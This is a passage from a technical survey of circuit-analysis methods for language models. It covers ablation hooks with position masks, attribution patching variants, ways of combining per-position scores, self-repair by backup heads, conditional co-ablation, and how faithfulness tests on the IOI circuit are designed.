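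They then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a small factor such as 0.001, which is almost the same as zero ablation, and counted how many answers stayed similar to the original ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 8.24% of retrieval answers stayed similar, compared with 84.71% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. The method worked less well in Llama-3.2-3B, where 80.10% of calculation answers stayed similar when they suppressed the calculation heads, but only 69.65% did when they suppressed random heads.

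The choice of the five tokens affects which heads this method finds. In an answer such as "Therefore, Alan collected 48 shells", a head that helps compute the number may be active at "collected", just before the model writes "48", while a head that tracks who collected the shells may be active at "Alan". Different tokens can therefore produce a different ranking of heads, which changes the loss of accuracy after ablation. For this reason, Ma and colleagues also tried alternative token positions.

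The suppression seems to apply to the whole text, since its formula doesn't single out any positions. Suppressing a head chosen for its activity in the answer could therefore do damage while the model processes the question. Suppressing the same heads in two separate runs, once only in the prompt and once from the last prompt position onwards, would show whether the damage arises in processing the question or in generating the answer.

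### A hook with an explicit position mask

Most of these mistakes come from code that selects positions implicitly, with an index such as 0 or −1. A mask that marks every position to be ablated, used in every pass, is safer. The simplified Python below shows a hook, which is a function that the software calls during the forward pass and that can change a component's output.

```
# real:   True for tokens, False for padding   [batch, columns]
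# length: number of real tokens in each prompt [batch, 1]
# The columns include room for the generated tokens.

pos = cumulative_sum(real, axis=1) - 1   # 0 at the first real token

everything = real & (pos > 0)            # all but the first position
end_only   = real & (pos == length - 1)  # last prompt position
answer     = real & (pos >= length - 1)  # END and generated tokens

def hook(output, start, target, value):
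    # output: the head's output in this pass   [batch, n, width]
    # start:  number of columns already cached (0 for the prompt)
    # target: one of the masks above
    # value:  replacement for every column     [batch, columns, width]
    n = output.shape[1]
    mask = target[:, start:start + n]
    new  = value[:, start:start + n]
    return where(mask[:, :, None], new, output)
```

Because `pos` counts only real tokens, the masks select the same words with left and right padding. The variable `start` keeps the mask aligned with the cache, so the code never treats a generated token as the first token of the prompt. For roles such as S2, or for labelled spans, the experimenter sets `target` from the labels and leaves the hook unchanged. The array `value` can hold zeros, one pooled mean, or a different mean for each position or role.

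Two quick tests catch most remaining errors. The first is to count the marked positions and check that the number matches the design. For example, `end_only` should mark exactly one position per prompt. The second is to print the tokens under the mask for a few prompts of different lengths and check that they are the ones the experimenter intended.

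## Combining scores from separate positions into one score per component

When a component is scored separately at each token position, an experimenter must combine those scores into one number to rank it against other components. The way they combine the scores can change which components rank highest. This problem arises most often with attribution patching, because the method produces a score for every position with almost no extra computation.

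### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces the ablated run with a linear estimate. Let $h_i$ be a component's output at position $i$ on the original prompt, $\tilde h_i$ its output on the matched prompt, and $m$ the metric. The gradient $\nabla_{h_i} m$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in $h_i$. The estimated drop in the metric is the difference between the two outputs times this gradient:

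$$\hat E_i = (h_i - \tilde h_i) \cdot \nabla_{h_i} m$$

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the output is (3, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 2) on the matched one, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The difference is (2, −1), so the estimated drop is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

The edge version, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, scores the connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

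$$g(u, v) = (z_u - \tilde z_u) \cdot \nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. This gradient covers only the routes to the prediction that pass through $v$, while the gradient at a component's output covers every route from there to the prediction.

Nanda estimates that the two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much compute as four forward passes. After that, each score takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. This reduces compute most for edges, because patching each edge separately would take one forward pass per edge for every prompt. When every position is kept separate, Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small for an average IOI prompt and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

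### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching can make large ones. Nanda compared the gradient estimate with real patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimate worked well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, and for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside heads. It worked badly for the whole residual stream, where patching makes a large change, and for the first MLP block. That block seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, so patching it amounts to swapping one word for another, and a linear approximation predicts the effect of that swap poorly.

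The estimate can also fail when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, then gives the first position a weight of 0.998. On the matched prompt the gap is −6 and the weight is 0.002, so patching lowers the weight by about 0.995. But the softmax is almost flat at a gap of 6, with a slope of 0.0025. The estimate multiplies this slope by the change of 12 in the gap, which gives a drop of only 0.03.

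Integrated gradients addresses this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, averaging the slope at gaps of 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5 gives an estimated drop of 0.96, close to the real one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this approach to edges in their 2024 method, EAP-IG. Its usual form blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and computes the gradient for each blend. Each blend takes an extra forward and backward pass. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this form performed best on average on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery, though other gradient-based methods remained competitive.

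AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, makes two corrections. The first recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key instead of relying on their slope, which gives the exact drop of 0.995 in the example. The second handles components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel out. Suppose a head raises the metric by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −3 instead of −2, the head scores 0 and looks irrelevant. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Blocking the layer responsible for the −3 leaves a score of 3, so the average is no longer zero.

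Integrated gradients and AtP* make the scores at individual positions more accurate, but an experimenter who wants one score per component still has to decide how to combine them.

### Signed sum, absolute sum and maximum

If $g_i$ is the score of an edge at position $i$, three common ways to combine the positions are

$$\Big|\sum_i g_i\Big| \qquad \sum_i |g_i| \qquad \max_i |g_i|$$

The table applies them to four invented edges.

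| Scores by position | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −95 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| 10 at each of two positions | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 at each of ten positions | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 30 at one position | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The edge with scores of +100 and −95 ranks last by signed sum, behind an edge that never scores more than 10, because its two scores sum to only 5. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. The edge with ten scores of 5 ranks first by signed sum, ahead of the edge with a single score of 30, but last by maximum. They call this overestimation, because the signed sum ranks many small effects above one large effect.

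Whether these are errors depends on what the score is meant to measure. Because the estimate is linear, the signed sum of the position scores is also the estimated effect of patching the edge at all positions at once. The signed sums, 5 for the first edge and 50 for the third, are therefore suitable for estimating how much the prediction would change if the edge were missing everywhere, though the effects of real ablations don't simply add up across positions.

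The signed sum is misleading for finding where in the prompt an edge acts, or for building a circuit that can include an edge at one position and leave it out at another. In such a circuit, the edge with ten scores of 5 takes up ten places and contributes 5 at each, while the edge with a single score of 30 contributes all 30 at one place. A circuit that includes the +100 but leaves out the opposing −95 would overshoot the full model by 95, even though leaving out both would change the result by only 5.

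The sum of absolute values avoids cancellation, but it accumulates noise. Suppose an edge has no real effect and its estimated score at each of 100 positions is randomly +1 or −1. Its signed sum is typically about 10 in magnitude and its maximum is 1, but its sum of absolute values is 100. The maximum avoids this accumulation but misses contributions that are small at each position and large in total.

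Scores can also cancel across prompts. If an edge scores +4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average of absolute values is 4. An experimenter can combine the two methods, for example by adding signed scores within each prompt and then averaging the absolute values of the totals. These choices could change the ranking, so describing the method only as "summing the scores" is incomplete.

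### How much the ranking changes on IOI

Haklay and colleagues measured cancellation and overestimation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They scored every edge at every position with edge attribution patching and ranked the edges by the sum of their absolute scores over positions and prompts. They then compared this ranking with two others. To measure cancellation, they added each edge's signed scores across positions within each prompt, then summed the absolute values of these totals over prompts. To measure overestimation, they took each edge's largest absolute score in each prompt and summed these over prompts.

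They then counted how many of the top edges in one ranking were missing from the top of the other. As a control, they combined scores the same way on three different subsets of the data, which shows how much the top edges change with the choice of prompts alone.

| Measure | Top edges | Cancellation | Its control | Overestimation | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that differ | 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
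| | 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| | 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |
| Rank correlation | 1% | 0.760 | 0.985 | 0.772 | 0.984 |
| | 5% | 0.831 | 0.991 | 0.811 | 0.993 |
| | 10% | 0.877 | 0.992 | 0.864 | 0.993 |

Changing how scores were combined across positions replaced about one in six of the edges in the top 1%, more than four times as many as changing the prompts did. All differences from the control were statistically significant. The effect was largest at the very top of the ranking, the part researchers usually go on to study.

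Still, about five in six of the top edges stayed the same, so this choice is unlikely to produce an entirely different circuit. The test can't show which ranking is better, because it compares estimates with each other and not with real ablations. It also can't show how much the signed sum and the maximum differ from each other, because it compares each of them only with the sum of absolute values.

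The way positions are combined might matter less for whole heads. When Nanda compared estimated and real patching for the heads of GPT-2 small, the results looked much the same whether he kept positions separate or patched them all together. He wasn't surprised, because each head in this task acts mainly at one position. If nearly all of a head's score comes from one position, the three ways of combining positions give almost the same number.

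### Scoring edges that cross positions

Haklay and colleagues avoid the reduction by keeping positions separate in the circuit itself. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each head at each position as a separate node. The formula $g(u, v)$ works only if $u$ and $v$ are at the same position, so PEAP needs another way to score the edges along which attention carries information between positions.

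A head at position $t$ depends on an earlier position $j$ in three ways. It compares its query vector $q_t$ with the key vector $k_j$ to get a score, the softmax function turns the scores for all positions into attention weights, and the head then adds up the value vectors $v_j$ in those proportions. PEAP therefore has three edges for each pair of positions:

- For the value edge, it replaces $v_j$ with its counterpart from the matched prompt and leaves the attention weights alone.
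- For the key edge, it replaces $k_j$ and recomputes all the attention weights, since raising one weight lowers the others.
- For the query edge, it replaces $q_t$, but only in the comparison with $k_j$, and again recomputes the weights.

Each replacement gives a new head output $\tilde h_t$. The score is the dot product of the change in output and the gradient with respect to the original output, $(h_t - \tilde h_t) \cdot \nabla_{h_t} m$.

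In an invented example, a head attends to two earlier positions with scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The value vectors measure 3 and −1 along the gradient, so the head's output measures 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 1 = 2.52.

| Edge from the first position | What changes | New output | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The value falls from 3 to 1 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| Key | The attention score falls from 2 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
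| Query | The attention score falls from 2 to −1 | 0.08 | 2.45 |

Recomputing the softmax, much as AtP* does, keeps a nearly flat attention curve from hiding the effect of a key or query. The step from the head's output to the metric is still a linear estimate.

To build a circuit from these scores, Haklay and colleagues start with the logits at the last position. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, even if an edge elsewhere has a larger one. They stop at a chosen number of edges and remove any node without a path back to the token embeddings.

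Positive and negative scores can still cancel in PEAP, because it adds signed scores within each labelled span and then averages the totals over prompts. Even when every span is one token long, an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can score near zero.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

On three tasks, Haklay and colleagues compared PEAP circuits with circuits that ignore position. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. They tested each circuit by ablating the edges outside it, so the tests show how the circuit behaves in the model and don't depend on the accuracy of the linear estimate.

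Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's score. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token, which they consider closer to the model's actual behaviour.

| Task | Model | Replacement for ablated edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Same prompt with a starting year ending in "01" | Similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges |
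| IOI | GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B | Prompt with three unrelated names | High hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | Mean over 16 prompts of four types | High hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes |

Greater-Than is the task of completing the year in which a war ended. The comparison covers circuits with tens to more than 100,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and thousands to millions in Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues present the results as curves rather than as a single pair of numbers for size and faithfulness. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, PEAP circuits did better than circuits without positions however the prompts were divided into spans, and the choice of division made no significant difference.

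Circuits that distinguish between positions are smaller partly because a circuit that ignores position must keep each chosen edge at every position. On a 12-token Greater-Than prompt, an edge between two components therefore counts 12 times, even if it matters at only one position. The larger count is a real drawback for someone who wants the smallest part of the computation that can do the task, but a circuit with a smaller count doesn't necessarily involve fewer heads or MLP blocks.

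The comparison also doesn't isolate the effects of cancellation and overestimation. PEAP keeps positions apart, adds separate edges for queries, keys and values across positions, and recomputes attention weights. Any of these could improve the circuits. A more direct test would combine the same position scores by signed sum, absolute sum and maximum, then compare the faithfulness of the three resulting position-independent circuits.

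The result was less clear for Winobias, a dataset that tests for gender bias. In one prompt, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", the model has to name the person "she" refers to. The correct answer is "doctor" and the stereotyped answer is "nurse". On prompts of this type, Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer 64.8% of the time and the correct one 34.5%. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts where the model gave the stereotyped answer, to find the components behind the bias.

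As Haklay and colleagues added edges, soft faithfulness at first fell sharply, because the small circuits favoured the correct answer over the stereotyped one. The bias returned in larger circuits. This reversal was stronger when the circuits distinguished between positions. They suggest that some components influence both answers. One would expect this pattern from edges with large opposing effects, because a circuit that includes the edges pushing one way but not yet those pushing the other can behave very differently from the full model.

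### A copying task in which positions matter less

Makou and colleagues found much less reason to keep scores from different positions separate. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. To test whether the models copy common and rare tokens differently, they drew tokens from four frequency bands, based on the models' training data, and added a control condition with mixed frequencies.

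For each model and condition, Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits, 75 in all, with the automated search ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023). In this setup, ACDC makes one decision per edge for all positions, so it would miss cases where the model uses the same edge for common and rare tokens but at different positions. To check for such cases, they scored every edge at every position with EAP-IG.

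The original and matched prompts were identical up to the repeated part, so the scores at the 17 positions before it were exactly zero. The position where the model makes its prediction accounted for 64% to 74% of the total absolute score over the remaining five positions. Adding signed scores across positions cancelled only 7% to 13% of the absolute total.

For each edge that two circuits shared, they then compared how its score was spread over the five positions in each circuit. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. Depending on the model, the similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically significant in every model, but it amounted to moving only one or two percentage points of the score between positions.

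Keeping positions separate also made little difference in the comparison of all the scores at once. The similarity between bands ranged from 0.948 to 0.987 with positions added together and from 0.949 to 0.982 with positions separate.

This doesn't contradict the IOI result, because Haklay and colleagues compared rankings from different ways of combining the same scores, while Makou and colleagues compared different kinds of input. If an edge scored +100 at one position and −95 at another in every frequency band, its signed sum would be 5 in every band. The bands would look identical, but the edge would still rank far lower by signed sum than by maximum.

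Scores can also cancel less in the copying task, because only five positions can have a score and one of them accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The matched IOI prompts differ from the first name onwards, and the known circuit has heads acting at S1+1, S2 and END, so an edge can have scores of opposite signs at more positions.

Even the modest cancellation in the copying task could change a list of top edges. Suppose two edges have absolute totals of 100 and 95 (invented numbers). If 10% of the first total cancels out and none of the second does, the signed sums are 90 and 95. The edges swap ranks, which changes the list if the cut-off falls between them. The swap would hardly affect a cosine similarity over all edges, because that depends mostly on the largest scores.

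Makou and colleagues are cautious about their check because they recomputed scores but didn't repeat the circuit search with separate positions. For the three larger models, the scores and the circuits also came from different amounts of data. Signed scores can cancel out across positions, so they can't tell whether a difference comes from which edges the model uses or where it uses them. They also didn't test whether position-specific circuits from one frequency band work on another, so the small difference they found isn't evidence that the model handles common and rare tokens differently. Their main conclusion, that the frequency bands share one mechanism, doesn't extend to individual positions, and they leave position-aware circuit discovery to future work.

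### Choosing how to combine positions

Nanda points out that in a first search through a model, missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one, because the experimenter can still rule out the unimportant one with real patching. This favours the maximum or the sum of absolute values over the signed sum. An edge with scores of +100 and −95 would be shortlisted under either of those methods, but its signed sum is only 5, so the experimenter may miss it.

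The signed sum is the right choice for estimating the effect of ablating a component at all positions. It is better to keep the scores separate if the circuit distinguishes between positions.

An experimenter who must report one score can show how much it hides with two ratios. Dividing the signed sum by the sum of absolute values gives 1 if nothing cancels out and 0 if everything does. Dividing the maximum by the sum of absolute values gives 1 if the whole effect is at one position, and a small number if it is spread over many. For the four invented edges, the ratios are:

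| Scores by position | Signed sum ÷ absolute sum | Maximum ÷ absolute sum |
|---|---|---|
| +100 and −95 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 10 at each of two positions | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 at each of ten positions | 1 | 0.10 |
| 30 at one position | 1 | 1 |

A single score per edge is most useful for comparing prompts of different lengths, which have no common set of positions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun scored each of the model's more than 79,000 edges by the effect of ablating it, then compared the edge rankings across combinations.

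Length can affect such a comparison. If one edge has the same small effect at every digit and another is used only at the last position, the first edge's total effect may grow as the numbers get longer while the second's stays the same. The ranking then changes even though the model still adds the same way. But length alone can't explain all of Sun's results. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into separate groups, although adding an eight-digit number to a two-digit one involves as many digits as the reverse.

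## Ablating single components or whole sets

Ablating heads one at a time can miss heads the model relies on, because other heads may make up for the loss. Ablating many heads at once avoids this problem, but the result depends more on the details of the test.

### Important heads that score near zero

In their 2022 work on the IOI task, Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads, which copy "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 small. Eight other heads, the Backup Name Mover Heads, had contributed little before the ablation but began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues named this pattern the Hydra effect in 2023, and researchers now usually call it self-repair.

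Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate for ablated Name Mover Heads. On their IOI prompts, ablating all three Name Mover Heads lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating heads one at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate for a missing Name Mover Head and contribute less while the Name Mover Heads are still working. Ablating all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

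To check that the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Self-repair also has a simpler source. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits. Ablating a component often shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda identified this as part of self-repair.

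*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) estimated the total for one model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Its components are much smaller than heads, since each is one MLP neuron or one number inside a head. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to the predicted token lowered that token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components. Some of it may come from the rescaling, because the study measures one token's logit rather than the difference between two tokens' logits.

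In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) found that ablating a group of 30 heads impaired GPT-2 small's copying of a random 128-token sequence much more than ablating only the five known induction heads, which were part of that group. Wang measured copying by how much lower the model's loss was on the copy than on the original. Mean-ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8% of this difference, and mean-ablating all 30 heads removed 94.7%. Random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the group of 30 removed a median of 1.9%.

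The paper describes the other 25 heads as redundant and says they have almost no effect individually. They could be backups for the five induction heads, or they could supply those heads with information through several interchangeable routes. Ablating all 25 while leaving the induction heads intact would help distinguish these explanations. It should do little damage if the 25 are only backups, and a lot if the induction heads need information from them.

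### Destroying a signal or restoring it

The direction of the patch determines which kinds of redundancy an experiment can find. Suppose that heads A and B both affect an answer whose logit difference is 3 when their signal gets through and 0 when it doesn't. The table shows the change in logit difference for three invented arrangements:

- **Duplicates:** both heads output the signal on the clean prompt, and later layers need only one copy.
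- **Dormant backup:** A outputs the signal, and B outputs it only if A is missing.
- **Both needed:** both heads output a signal, and later layers need the two together.

| Intervention | Duplicates | Dormant backup | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, ablate A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean prompt, ablate B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean prompt, ablate both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean prompt with A already ablated, ablate B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
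| Corrupt prompt, restore A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupt prompt, restore B | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Destroying the signal in one head at a time finds both A and B only when the model needs both. Restoring the signal in one head at a time finds them when they are duplicates, but misses B when it is a dormant backup for A. This is because the experimenter restores B to its value from the clean run, in which A was working and B had no output to restore.

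The backups in GPT-2 small fall between duplicates and dormant backups, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model and more once the Name Mover Heads are removed. Restoring their clean outputs would detect the 0.57 but not the increase.

Chen and colleagues combined the two directions in 2025 to find redundant paths that standard circuit searches miss. The combination should work well for duplicates, but to find a fully dormant backup, the experimenter has to ablate it while the head it replaces is also missing, as in the fourth row.

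### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set $S$ of heads that the experimenter already considers important. They then look for heads whose importance grows when $S$ is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits $z$.
2. Ablate each remaining head $u$ alone and record the logits $z_u$.
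3. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the logits $z_S$.
4. Ablate each remaining head along with $S$ and record the logits $z_{S,u}$.
5. Subtract the size of the head's effect in the intact model from the size of its effect without $S$, and rank the heads by the result.

The score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S,u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

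$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_k (v_k - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $k$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by these probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

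Because of the subtraction, this ranks heads by how much the size of their effect changes, not by their overall importance. To use invented numbers, a head whose effect has a size of 2 both with and without $S$ scores 0, while a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model aren't always enough to identify a backup. They construct two heads with the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, although one is a perfect backup and the other does nothing. Any score based only on these measurements is therefore the same for both heads, but the effects of ablating them differ once $S$ is removed.

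They tested the method on the IOI circuit, with the three Name Mover Heads as $S$ and the other 141 heads as candidates, to see whether the eight documented backups would rank near the top. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
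| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The means and resampled values came from the same IOI prompts, pooled over all token positions. The Gaussian values came from a distribution with the head's own mean and spread, unlike the noise that other studies add to token embeddings.

Changing the replacement value changed the AUC by up to 0.15 for single ablation but by only 0.033 for conditional co-ablation. Zeros did worst with both methods, possibly because they also remove constant outputs that have nothing to do with copying names. But conditional co-ablation with zeros still did far better than single ablation with any value, so what else was ablated mattered more for finding backups than the replacement value did.

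Several controls support this. Ranking heads by their effect after removing $S$, without the subtraction, gave an AUC of 0.758. When Gong and colleagues replaced $S$ with 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the average AUC fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the Name Mover Heads in particular. Holding the model's normalisation factors at their intact values raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups stand out.

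The subtraction also works with attribution patching. The gradient-based method AtP* had an AUC of 0.665 in the intact model and 0.779 with $S$ removed, but the difference between its two scores had an AUC of 0.938. Experimenters who already have attribution patching code can therefore run it twice and subtract, using a fraction of the compute of the full method, which takes 283 forward passes per prompt on top of the intact run.

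These AUCs make the method look more precise than it is, because only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. With zero ablation, its top eight heads included four of them, and its top 20 included six. The other high-ranking heads may be backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list. Holding the method's top eight at their intact outputs reduced the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. But a larger reduction doesn't prove that a head is a backup. Another selection method chose heads that produced a reduction of 1.97, even though removing them was less similar to removing the documented backups.

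A more basic limitation is that the experimenter has to choose $S$ in advance. In this circuit, ablating single heads may not identify the Name Mover Heads, because the backup heads hide their importance too. Measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits would be a better starting point.

Results beyond the IOI backups are weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected improved an induction circuit more than adding random heads did, but more than adding the model's next induction heads in only five.

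Backups also make circuits harder to test. A circuit that leaves them out can reproduce the intact model well, because backups do little in the intact model. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness as well as faithfulness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two responded alike. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads from the full model and from three circuits, then compared the drops in logit difference. The circuit's drop differed from the full model's by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published circuit, and 0.24 when the eight heads their method ranked highest were added to the circuit without backups.

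### Ablating everything outside the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their circuit as the logit difference recovered:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)_{\text{correct}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}]} \times 100\%$$

$M(x)$ gives the full model's logits on prompt $x$, and $F(x)$ gives the logits with everything outside the circuit ablated. The published 87% for the IOI circuit is this percentage. A score below 0% means the circuit prefers the wrong name. A score above 100% means it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it also fails to reproduce the model.

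Miller and colleagues repeated this test in 2024 and changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate without distinguishing token positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than with the subject second |
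| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

Switching from node ablation to edge ablation is the most revealing change. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact. For example, a Previous Token Head can still send information directly to a Name Mover Head, although the published circuit has no such edge. Edge ablation removes these extra connections and raised the score, so on balance they must have reduced the model's preference for the right answer.

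Ablating edges at the positions the circuit specifies gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this test matches the published hypothesis better than any of their others. The circuit seems to lack connections that restrain the full model's preference for the right name.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. This difference and the effect of the averaging set may have the same cause. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven three-name prompts per template. An average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which can push the model towards a wrong answer. These traces fade as the number of prompts grows and are strongest in resampling, which amounts to averaging over one prompt.

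### What each position condition keeps

The paper's general formula replaces each activation, at each position, that isn't part of the circuit. The results on token positions are easy to misread if "ablating all positions" is taken to mean replacing every activation, including the circuit's own. The table applies the formula to the four conditions.

| Condition | Kept | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, specified positions | Each circuit head, only at the positions where the circuit places it | Circuit heads at all other positions, and every other head at every position |
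| Nodes, all positions | Each circuit head at every position | Every other head at every position |
| Edges, specified positions | Each circuit edge, only at its specified positions | Circuit edges at all other positions, and every other edge at every position |
| Edges, all positions | Each circuit edge at every position | Every other edge at every position |

A "kept" head computes its output in the usual way, but the ablation may have changed its inputs, so its output may differ from the original.

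Miller and colleagues don't specify what stays intact in the two all-position conditions, so those rows reflect the most natural reading of their paper. On this reading, the all-position test keeps more of the original model, so one might expect it to give higher scores. It did for the Docstring circuit, described below, where restricting the heads to their specified positions lowered the scores sharply, but on IOI the all-position scores were lower.

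The two results are compatible, because keeping more of a model doesn't always raise its score. In the Docstring model, the circuit's heads seem to do important work at positions that the circuit leaves out. In GPT-2 small, the heads' outputs at such positions would have to reduce the preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues don't test this explanation for IOI.

The specified-position test could also be read as ablating outside heads only at the positions that the circuit uses, though this doesn't match the formula. The all-position test would then remove more, so lower IOI scores would be expected, but the Docstring result would be harder to explain. Anyone who reports such a test can prevent this confusion by listing what the ablation keeps, as in the table.

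### Averages can hide failures on single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. One could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. The two methods can give very different results, as an invented example with two prompts shows.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
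| Ratio of averages | 2.25 | 2 | 89% |
| Average of ratios | | | 137.5% |

The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a strong preference, while the average of ratios gives enormous weight to prompts on which it barely has one. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found several IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

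These outliers are mostly a problem with the metric, but even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average, since otherwise its components may have been chosen partly because their errors cancel out.

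Neither way of averaging detects this kind of cancellation. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, while the circuit has 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest. Both methods give 100%. The average absolute difference between circuit and model is 2, which reveals the mismatch, and this measure doesn't become huge when the full model's logit difference is near zero. Reporting it next to the percentage would take little extra work.

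### The Docstring and Sports Players circuits

In 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak described the Docstring circuit in a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. The model reads the first line of a Python function, which lists arguments such as "file, run, client", and then a description that covers "file" and "run". It should then predict "client". They reported that the correct name got the highest logit on 58% of prompts with the circuit and 56% with the full model.

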